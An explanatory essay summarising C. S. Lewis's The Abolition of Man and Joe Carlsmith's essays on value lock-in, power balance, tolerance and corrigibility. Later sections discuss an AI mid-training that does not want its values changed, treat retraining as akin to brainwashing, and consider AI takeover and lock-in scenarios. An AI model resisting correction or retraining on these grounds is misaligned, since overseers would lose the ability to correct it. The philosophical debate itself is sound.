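Lewis starts with a school textbook whose authors claim that a man who calls a waterfall sublime is only describing his own feelings. He fears pupils will conclude that all value judgements only describe feelings, and that none of them matters. He believes that some responses fit their objects and others don't. For example, he admits he doesn't enjoy the company of small children, and regards this as a defect in himself, like being tone deaf. He calls the objective moral law behind such judgements the Tao, and finds it in Plato, Confucius, Hinduism, Judaism and Christianity. An appendix collects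 sayings from Egypt, Babylon, Norse poems and elsewhere, though Lewis says that agreement between cultures could not prove the Tao valid.

He argues that nobody can invent a new morality from scratch. The fact that an action will preserve society gives people no reason to do it unless they already accept that society ought to be preserved. Instincts can't settle the matter either, because they conflict and we need some standard for choosing between them. A reformer who dismisses duties to parents for the sake of future generations got the duty to future generations from the same tradition. People can still improve the Tao from within, as a poet changes a language.

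In the last lecture, Lewis writes that what we call man's power over nature is a power "exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". The owner of an aeroplane, for example, can refuse to carry you, and its pilot can bomb you. Lewis argues that each generation also has power over the next. If one age learns to make its descendants whatever it pleases, everyone born later will be weaker, even if they have wonderful machines. For the sake of argument, he places this age in the thirtieth century (the hundredth in the version Carlsmith quotes) and imagines a few hundred people ruling billions upon billions.

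Lewis calls these people the conditioners. Teachers have always tried to shape children, but the conditioners would have techniques that worked, and they would no longer feel bound by the Tao. A Roman father who told his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country believed it himself. Lewis compares him to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly. He compares someone who teaches the same lesson only because it is useful to the survivors to a poultry-keeper, who shapes the birds "for purposes of which the birds know nothing".

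Lewis thinks the conditioners, even if they aren't wicked, have nothing left to guide them. Since they can produce any conscience they like, they can't use conscience to choose which one to produce. All that remains is "I want", and their wants will come from "heredity, digestion, the weather, and the association of ideas". The deeper atheist worries that such influences, indigestion for example, will change their values. At the moment of its final victory over nature, humanity would be at the mercy of whatever impulses nature had put into a few people. Lewis concludes that only a law above both rulers and ruled can keep ruling from being tyranny.

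### How alignment could put people in their place

Carlsmith considers the book philosophically sloppy in places, but he recognises the situation it describes. In Yudkowsky's story, AGI hugely increases the power to predict and control nature. Alignment researchers treat values as natural phenomena that engineers can shape, and Yudkowsky doesn't believe in a Tao. So if alignment *succeeds*, some people, quite possibly alive today, could decide what later generations will value.

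The people deciding these values might be a dictator and his friends. But Carlsmith points out that even a global, democratic process would involve very few people compared with the number it affected. If all eight billion people alive today took part, and a thousand times as many lived afterwards, the participants would make up about 0.1% of the total.

Yudkowsky proposes "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and would act on those wishes where they agree. This is much better than having programmers impose their opinions. But Carlsmith says that, on Lewis's view, it still only spreads the influence among the present generation, whose natural preferences are as arbitrary as anyone's. A reader objected that the process could include new generations as they were born. That would help,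 although the people who set it up would still have chosen the procedure and raised the first newcomers.

People also can't simply decline to choose the values of future generations. Carlsmith notes that anyone who builds an AI gives it some values, and on Yudkowsky's view, an AI with values that are easy to instill will kill you. People who refuse to influence the values of future humans leave those values to chance, or to others who haven't refused.

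### Does this make them tyrants?

Even if Carlsmith accepted that anyone who shapes later people's values without the Tao is a tyrant, that unwelcome conclusion would not be evidence that the Tao exists. He calls arguing for the Tao in this way a scare tactic, and complains that Lewis has almost nothing to say to a person who really is in a world without objective morality. The complaint fits Lewis's third lecture better than his second, where he says that a doctrine might be true even if accepting it destroyed us, and then argues against subjectivism on other grounds.

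Carlsmith is less sure than many anti-realists that moral realism is false. He thinks the strongest objection to moral realism is that it's hard to see how we could know the moral facts, but similar puzzles arise about mathematics and consciousness. If there is a Tao, he wants people to be able to notice it, and he agrees with Lewis that powerful subjectivists might lose sight of it.

If there is no Tao, Lewis's argument condemns far more people than the conditioners. He faults them less for how much power they have than for using it with no higher law behind them. Without a Tao, the Roman father does the same, whatever he teaches. He can't just help his son discover what the boy already values, because a small child has few settled values to discover. Carlsmith imagines a parent who wonders whether to teach a child to share, in case the child is at heart a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist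 who praised selfishness. There may be no answer, since the child may not yet be anything in particular at heart. Adults are partly unformed too, so the argument would also require friends, lovers and artists to stop influencing each other.

Lewis would be repeating the scare tactic if he replied that this shows how badly we need the Tao. A better defence would be that the father's son can meet other people and rebel, while the conditioners' subjects can't. This difference matters whether or not there is a Tao.

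### Alice and Bob

Carlsmith also thinks Lewis confuses changing a person with changing which person will exist. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. You can divert it to a button that will instead create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and would very much want to be created. Diverting the boulder is different from rewiring Alice's brain without her consent, because Alice never exists. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that our choices about future generations are nearly always of this kind, because they affect who will be born.

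One reader objected that Lewis had education in mind, which changes children who already exist. That is true of the textbook, but Lewis also lists eugenics among the conditioners' methods, so the distinction between creating people and changing them applies to part of his case. It helps AI developers less because, as Carlsmith admits, they don't create a finished mind all at once. They adjust it repeatedly during training, and partway through it may already be like Alice and not want to change.

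Another objection is that the person with the boulder does very little. Choosing between two buttons supplies one bit of information, so something else must have worked out all the details of what Bob loves. If there is any tyranny here, the designer is to blame, and AI developers are designers. The objection seems right about who is responsible, but it doesn't show that Bob is a slave, since he is the same Bob whoever designed him.

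To show that Bob is free, Carlsmith gives him a machine that can make either joy or paperclips. You created Bob because you knew he would choose joy. But nobody forces him, and he can think for as long as he likes before he picks joy because he loves it. Similarly, if you learned today that a powerful being had made you because it liked the goals you would have, you could still quit your job and join the circus. Both examples reflect compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though earlier causes explain it.

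But suppose the creator looks through millions of possible people and picks Bob *because* he will choose joy. If Bob were someone who would choose paperclips, he would never have received the machine. One reader concluded that Bob's choice can then affect whether he exists, but not what the machine makes. If the creator had picked him for his sense of humour instead, the decision would have been up to Bob. A whole generation of Bobs could therefore be free in Carlsmith's sense and still have no say in the future, which is much of what Lewis meant by calling later generations weaker.

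Bob's gladness to be alive doesn't settle the matter either. Carlsmith mentions a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. The copies would be as glad to exist as Bob is. Carlsmith made a similar point against Hanson: later people's gladness is a poor test of whether their ancestors chose well.

### Keeping one's values without the Tao

Lewis expects people who see values as natural phenomena to end up treating trees as timber and other people as raw material. Carlsmith replies that naturalists can be vegetarians, tree-huggers and art critics. Yudkowsky, for example, writes passionately about finding joy in the merely real. The conditioners can refuse to make themselves love rocks and suffering instead of joy, because they love joy and don't want to create a world without it.

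Lewis would object that their love of joy is then being used to judge itself. Carlsmith agrees, but thinks people have always had to judge their values by those same values, and that the power to change them only makes this harder to ignore. People can still act on the values they have now, just as someone who could redefine "dog" tomorrow to mean cats can still talk sensibly about dogs today.

This answers the claim that the conditioners *must* lose their values. Lewis also doubts that anyone in history has stepped outside traditional morality, gained power and used it benevolently. Carlsmith's naturalist hasn't stepped outside it in the same way, since she keeps most of the ordinary norms and only explains them differently. Neither Lewis nor Carlsmith has much evidence on the psychological question of whether people would hold to those norms as firmly once they could rewrite them.

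### Can anyone fix values for good?

Lewis thanks the "beneficent obstinacy" of real mothers, nurses and children for defeating earlier plans to shape people. Plato wanted the state to raise infants, and Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry. A reader of Carlsmith's essay turned these failures into a general objection. Societies push back, and leaders who start convicting people without trial come under pressure once the injustices become known. On this view, people who try to decide the values of future generations are more likely to fail than to become tyrants.

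Such pressure works only while people still mind injustice and can act against it. Conditioners who decided what people minded would remove the cause of the revolt. In *C. S. Lewis*, a summary of the lectures, Smilde states explicitly that the outcome is irreversible if a perfect genetic science is perfectly applied.

Controlling people's values for very long periods would require a very low yearly risk of failure. A hypothetical regime with a 1% chance each year of losing control of people's values would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century, and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it would need to keep the yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million.

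AI might reduce the risk in ways that no dynasty could. Kings die and their heirs want different things, but software can run indefinitely, and its guardians can compare each copy with the original. In a 2022 report, the fullest discussion Carlsmith cites, Lukas Finnveden and colleagues argued that AGI would make very long-lasting lock-in technically feasible. Carlsmith finds something like this "worryingly plausible", though far from guaranteed. But exact copying would not stop a rival with its own machines, or ensure that the guardians applied old instructions sensibly to situations their authors never imagined.

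Even if values change faster than ever, as Hanson seems to forecast, somebody could later gain the means to stop the change. Lewis's dominant age fits this pattern, breaking with the generations before it and then controlling all those after it.

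## Limits on control: Carlsmith's recommendations and their later course, 2024 to 2026

At the end of *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith advises people to be wary of dwelling on which people or AIs have good enough values to be trusted to set the values of everyone who comes later. Hardly anyone could be sure of meeting that standard, and human societies have never depended on anyone meeting it. His recommendations, spread over the later essays, mostly concern how agents can live together when none of them deserves that much trust.

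### Balance of power

People don't know what their neighbours would do as superintelligent dictators, and Carlsmith points out that we have deliberately organised society so that we don't have to find out. Constitutions divide power, and most people are too weak to impose their values on everyone else anyway. On this view, the alignment problem is less about values and more about the balance of power, because an AI that nobody could check would be frightening for much the same reason as a person nobody could check.

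Carlsmith doesn't find this very comforting, because AI might upset every existing balance of power. Some people answer Yudkowsky by predicting many AIs with different values instead of a single ruler. But a world of staple-maximisers and thumbtack-maximisers, fighting and trading with each other, could have no dictator and also no living humans. Yudkowsky expects that such AIs might well make deals with each other, and that humans would be too weak to bargain for a place in them. Carlsmith concludes that goodness needs enough power behind it to be protected, though that power needn't be dictatorial.

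A commenter on the essay suspected that it rested on a stronger claim, that every powerful newcomer with different values makes our situation worse. That claim would imply that ordinary population growth is bad. If human values differ as much as the deeper atheist fears, each newborn is one more agent with the wrong values, and everyone else's share of power shrinks. Yet the commenter doubts that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion, and equally doubts that 8 billion humans would be worse off living beside 8 billion AIs that were on average nine times as powerful. Humans would then hold a tenth of the total power, the same share that today's population would have in a world of 80 billion people.

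The comparison shows that a smaller share isn't bad in itself, since a tenth of a very rich world may be worth more than the whole of a poor one. But people can accept population growth for reasons that may not carry over to AI. Babies arrive helpless, grow up among the people already here, and don't band together against their elders. The commenter grants that the outcome could be very bad if the AIs were warlike, stood outside human culture or formed a natural coalition against us. Yudkowsky expects something close to that, so he and the commenter disagree less about how many AIs there will be than about whether they will unite against humans.

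### Being nicer than a paperclipper

In the sixth essay, *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclipper), Carlsmith starts by noting that human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. A utilitarian with enough power would therefore have a reason to kill everyone and use their atoms for "hedonium", an imagined material that produces pleasure as efficiently as possible, even though its goal is much better than making paperclips.

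So something other than their favourite use for matter must hold most people back. Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens whose society he wanted to change. Yudkowsky granted that Fridman, being nice, would not slaughter them all on his way out. Carlsmith thinks a nice agent gives some weight to other agents' preferences for their own sake, so the aliens' wish not to die is in itself a reason not to kill them.

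Other reasons can outweigh it. An agent that only satisfied everyone's preferences would have to satisfy sadists too, and Carlsmith rejects that extreme. He wants humans to be the sort of agents that aliens would not need to fear if they found they were about to create us. We would not kill or enslave the aliens, and we would help them on their own terms when doing so required little sacrifice.

Much of this niceness consists of respecting boundaries, the norms that mark what belongs to each agent. Carlsmith uses "meddling preferences" for preferences about what other people do within their own sphere. A strict utilitarian has many of them. For example, if Jim watches trashy television in a drunken haze but would get more pleasure from Mozart, the utilitarian prefers that he listen to Mozart. A liberal leaves Jim alone unless he is doing something like torturing a child in his living room.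 Carlsmith expects that people will have to extend this exception to digital minds on home computers.

### The humans who like paperclips

People who worry about AI usually fear both that AIs will kill them and take their property, and that AIs will steer the future by their own values instead of human ones. Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to separate these fears, and stresses that he is not predicting how misaligned AIs will behave.

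In a society much like ours, a sect of humans who like paperclips appears in the 1960s. They are kind and law-abiding, and they spend their own money on boxes of paperclips, which they stack in their backyards. Few liberals would object to this, just as few would object to Alicia down the street listening to noise music or Jason being a Mormon. The sect's members have different values from their neighbours, but nobody needs to defend themselves against the sect.

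Now suppose the sect is cleverer and better coordinated than everyone else. Its members grow rich through honest trade that also benefits their customers, and analysts predict that within a few decades they will have more power than all other groups combined. We also somehow know that they will never turn on anyone. The rest of humanity will keep secure backyards, enormous by today's standards, but most of the galaxies will become paperclips.

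Carlsmith thinks this would be a "catastrophic waste of potential", but a very different kind of disaster from murder. If someone breaks into your house to kill you, you may do things in self-defence that would otherwise be wrong. But the distant galaxies aren't ours in any meaningful sense, and competing for them is more like racing another country to settle empty land. He thinks we may run that race, but may not attack peaceful competitors on the grounds that we would use the land better.

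The thought experiment depends on the stipulation that the sect stays peaceful, which no one could know about a real group with so much power. "Law-abiding" would also mean less as the sect gained influence over the laws. Respect for boundaries gives the least guidance about the galaxies, where the stakes are highest, because nobody has drawn boundaries there yet. A rule of first come, first served would give nearly everything to whoever expanded fastest. An equal division among everyone alive would leave the sect with only its share, at least until it bought out the others. Both rules are compatible with tolerance, but the first leads to a universe of paperclips much faster. Carlsmith recognizes that the ethics of property is unsettled, and asks whether one could tax rich paperclippers to help poor lovers of staples.

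Carlsmith doesn't think tolerance is enough for a good future. Property rights and democratic laws could survive in a world that had lost love, joy and even consciousness. To prevent this, agents who care about these things must have enough power to preserve them.

### A share for AIs

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would give all living humans a say in the future, partly because he thinks programmers who consulted only themselves would be acting like jerks. Carlsmith asks why only humans should have a say. By the time it is implemented, people may share the world with AIs that are at least as intelligent as humans and that matter morally. Excluding them for not being human would be mere prejudice. Excluding them because their values would make the future worse by our lights would also justify excluding many humans, and in the end might leave only the programmers.

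As of 2008, Yudkowsky mainly advised against creating such AIs until humanity was much more ready. Carlsmith agrees, but worries that people will create them anyway and will need a better plan.

Carlsmith is also unusually open to tolerating AIs that may not be conscious. In his example, aliens examine human brains and decide that we lack what they call consciousness, because our introspection works differently from theirs. We would not accept that this entitled them to torture us. But if consciousness isn't the test, he needs another way to decide which systems count as fellow citizens and which, like thermostats, do not. His best guess is that it depends roughly on agency and cognitive sophistication.

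Including AIs might be prudent as well as fair. Secure boundaries save resources people would otherwise waste on conflict, and free societies attract talent. Carlsmith mentions the European scientists, some of them German, who worked on the atomic bomb for the Allies rather than the Nazis. Such benefits mostly arise between parties of similar strength, but Yudkowsky expects either AIs or humans to end up with all the power. Carlsmith thinks there may be crucial stages before that when neither side can count on winning. An AI that expected a fair share would then have a reason to work with humans and something to lose by fighting them.

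One reader thought Carlsmith was too eager to hand over resources. If we owe these AIs a share and withhold it until we understand ethics better, we wrong beings who are, by assumption, glad to exist, but perhaps we can compensate them later. If we owe them nothing and give them a share anyway, much of the future may be permanently wasted. The reader also asked why AIs we happen to have created should have a stronger claim than the countless possible ones we haven't.

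The last point would excuse too much, because parents owe their living children things that they don't owe to children they never had. The argument for waiting is harder to answer, but it assumes that waiting does little harm, and nobody can compensate an AI that its owners have deleted. An AI that is repeatedly told "later" by people who benefit from the delay may also stop believing them, which would defeat the prudential case for including it. A modest, irrevocable share would risk far less waste than an equal vote on the fate of the galaxies, and it might be enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

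### Changing a mind that already exists

Sharing power with other agents leaves open how far one may go in changing what they want. In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith offers some tests that need no Tao behind them. It matters whether the other person consents, understands what the encounter might do to them, and is free to stay out of it. The route of influence matters too. He is generally happy for others to try thought experiments on him in the hope of changing his moral views. He would not be happy for them to use gradient descent on his brain. (Gradient descent is the standard method of training a neural network, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring its output closer to a target.)

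These tests don't become idle if there is an objective morality. Christians can believe they know the truth and still oppose inquisitions.

AI developers do use gradient descent, and an AI partway through training may, like Alice, not want to change. If it also has moral status, further training starts to look like brainwashing. In the Stanford lecture, Carlsmith says that developers already treat AIs in ways that would be totally unacceptable if done to humans, and that they need to face the trade-offs they are making.

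Carlsmith doesn't conclude that retraining is always wrong. Suppose you see, from far off, a Nazi about to kill five children. You have no bullets, only a dart with a drug that will permanently make him kind and disloyal to Hitler. He would never agree to this, even after long reflection. If you shoot, he will put down his weapon and play with the children on the grass. Carlsmith thinks you may shoot the dart, and that it would be a better choice than a bullet if you had both.

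The dart is justified only because the Nazi is about to commit murder. It would not be justified against a peaceful woman stacking paperclips in her backyard, however odd her values. Carlsmith draws the same line for AIs with moral status. It may be right to change an AI's values so that it respects other people's basic boundaries, especially if no other safe and peaceful option is available. It is much harder to justify changing them further, to make the AI just like us or an ideal servant, when it poses no threat and wants to remain itself.

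AI developers will rarely have evidence as clear as the Nazi's drawn gun. They must usually act on a suspicion about what a system might do once it is stronger, which is closer to locking someone up for a crime they may commit one day. They also made the supposed aggressor, and Carlsmith acknowledges that this complicates the moral story. An AI's consent does not easily resolve these problems, because the same training that shapes its other values can teach it to consent. Its agreement would be better evidence if its trainers had not aimed to produce that agreement, or if the AI sometimes refused.

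Brainwashing is less of a concern for agents that don't exist yet, but Carlsmith lists other ways that creating them could go wrong. The new agents might resent having been created, or having the values they were given. Their makers might owe them more than they are willing to give, or might later regret the values they chose. Carlsmith wants civilisation to become far wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about its long-term course, and he doesn't think clever AI advisers would make us ready to rush that choice. He also wants the process of choosing to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate.

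This is probably his most important recommendation about lock-in, and it is hard to carry out without some of the power he distrusts. If one country or company is about to make an irrevocable choice, somebody has to be able to stop it. An authority that can do this everywhere has something in common with Alexander's Gardener, even if its only job is to prevent such choices.

### Green

Carlsmith thinks a person who kept all these rules would still be missing something. In the eighth essay, *On green*, he borrows the five colours of the card game Magic: The Gathering as names for things that move people. White is morality, blue is knowledge, black is power and red is passion. He has no single word for green, which he associates with nature, tradition, humility and yin. One of his examples of green is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*. Ogion once calmed an earthquake,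 but he lets the rain fall on him when other wizards would use magic to keep it off.

Yudkowsky's story *The Sword of the Good* (2009) attacks this kind of wizard. A Lord of Dark wants to cast a Spell of Ultimate Power and remake the world. The wizards object that he will upset the balance of nature, and he replies that they talk about balance whenever they don't want to bother helping the poor and the sick. The hero comes to agree, kills a wizard at the Lord's request, and gives the Lord a magic sword that destroys anyone with bad intentions. The Lord survives touching it, and the hero lets him cast the spell.

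Carlsmith has some sympathy with the complaint about the wizards, but the ending alarms him. The hero gives unlimited power to someone who answers to nobody, and kills someone without asking whether it is necessary. The sword tests only for good intentions, which are not enough to make a ruler safe. Carlsmith allows that Yudkowsky may have wanted readers to notice this, and adds that Yudkowsky does not in fact advocate building AGI as fast as possible.

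Other colours can explain part of what green adds, since someone who wants to redesign an ecosystem may know too little or may violate others' rights. But Carlsmith thinks green also involves a respect that these explanations miss. It seems wrong to him to casually cut down an ancient redwood for timber, and when he stands in front of one, he isn't thinking about vaccines the forest might yield or whether the tree is conscious. He imagines a similar respect for an emissary from a civilisation billions of years old. We should be wary of such a being, and its values might be bad, but it would be a mistake to only grade its abilities and goals by our own standards. People can also enjoy meeting something they don't control, and many would not want complete control even if they could have it.

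Researchers have tried to build something like this restraint into machines. Carlsmith mentions work on "soft optimisation", on AIs that have little impact, and on "corrigible" AIs, which let people correct them. The goal is a powerful mind that doesn't push the universe to an extreme even though it doesn't share our exact values. Yudkowsky has largely given up on this research because he thinks such restraint is unnatural in an agent smart enough to get things done. Carlsmith concedes that Yudkowsky may be right, but suspects that the problem could be a philosophy that has no good way of describing restraint.

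The ninth essay, *On attunement*, is about the part of green that matters most to Carlsmith, a receptiveness to meaning in the world that he calls attunement. The novelist Zadie Smith, for example, hated Joni Mitchell's music for years. Then she found herself humming one of the songs at the ruins of Tintern Abbey, and after that visit the music began to move her to tears. She seemed to have noticed something that had been there all along. Carlsmith suspects that wisdom requires attunement as well as accurate beliefs and effective action, and he says that nobody has a settled programme for becoming wise.

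It is hard to build safeguards on such experiences. One person can feel certain that an old custom is precious while another feels just as certain that it is cruel, and attunement gives no way to decide between them. Carlsmith admits that he can't pin down the respect he has in mind and that it may be confused. He also worries that green encourages people to accept the status quo and hope for too little. It is unclear whether green can explain why people should cure cancer or why they should have fought the Nazis.

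### Smallpox

Because of these doubts, Carlsmith ends the series by defending yang. In *Loving a world you don't trust*, he says he was afraid he had written too many soft and pretty things about letting go. He argues that bad things can just be bad, and that people don't have to find something sacred in them. His clearest example, in both the essay and the later lecture, is smallpox, an entirely natural disease that humans eradicated. He thinks we can do more of this.

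Carlsmith calls the outlook behind this defence humanism. A humanist in his sense accepts that the universe is indifferent and that people have to look after each other, but need not feel alienated from the world. He points out that you can love a five-year-old without trusting him with your finances. Similarly, someone can revere parts of nature without expecting help from it.

The eradication of smallpox shows that control can be plainly good, but it is an easy case. Hardly anyone wanted the virus to survive, and eradicating it didn't require anyone to rule the world or decide what later generations would care about. Much of what people might do with advanced AI, such as abolishing death or redesigning wild ecosystems to prevent animal suffering, would be far more controversial. Carlsmith doesn't offer a rule for these cases. He says we need a mix of yin and yang that suits each case, and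 that wisdom consists mainly in working out the particulars.

### From the essays to Anthropic

A reader of Carlsmith's introduction to the series agreed with most of what he argues directly, but disagreed with others who took it to mean that niceness and boundaries could be the basis of a concrete response to the danger from superintelligent AI. The reader replied that this would be nice, but "no such viable plan exists".

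The criticism is largely fair. Carlsmith says he would like a distribution of power that gives AIs a reason to cooperate, but he leaves the details for another time. In the last essay, he admits that he has left many of the hardest questions unaddressed. His recommendations do rule some things out, such as giving unchecked power to well-meaning programmers, or rewriting a peaceful AI merely because it is different. But they don't settle who should check a powerful AI, or what to do about a competitor who ignores the rules.

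Carlsmith can't leave all such questions open in his job at Anthropic. He announced the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post dated 3 November 2025. He shared the post with both organisations before publishing it but wrote that he was speaking only for himself (Carlsmith, 2025). According to Forethought's biography, he works on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have.

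The job puts Carlsmith close to the position of the people his essays worry about. A few employees of one company are helping to choose the values of a mind that very many people will use, and the company will instil those values through the kind of training he compared to brainwashing. *On the abolition of man* argues that declining to choose only leaves the choice to chance or to somebody else, which is a reason to take such a job. But by his own tests, the legitimacy of the choice would depend on who else has a say and whether anyone can later undo what the company has done.
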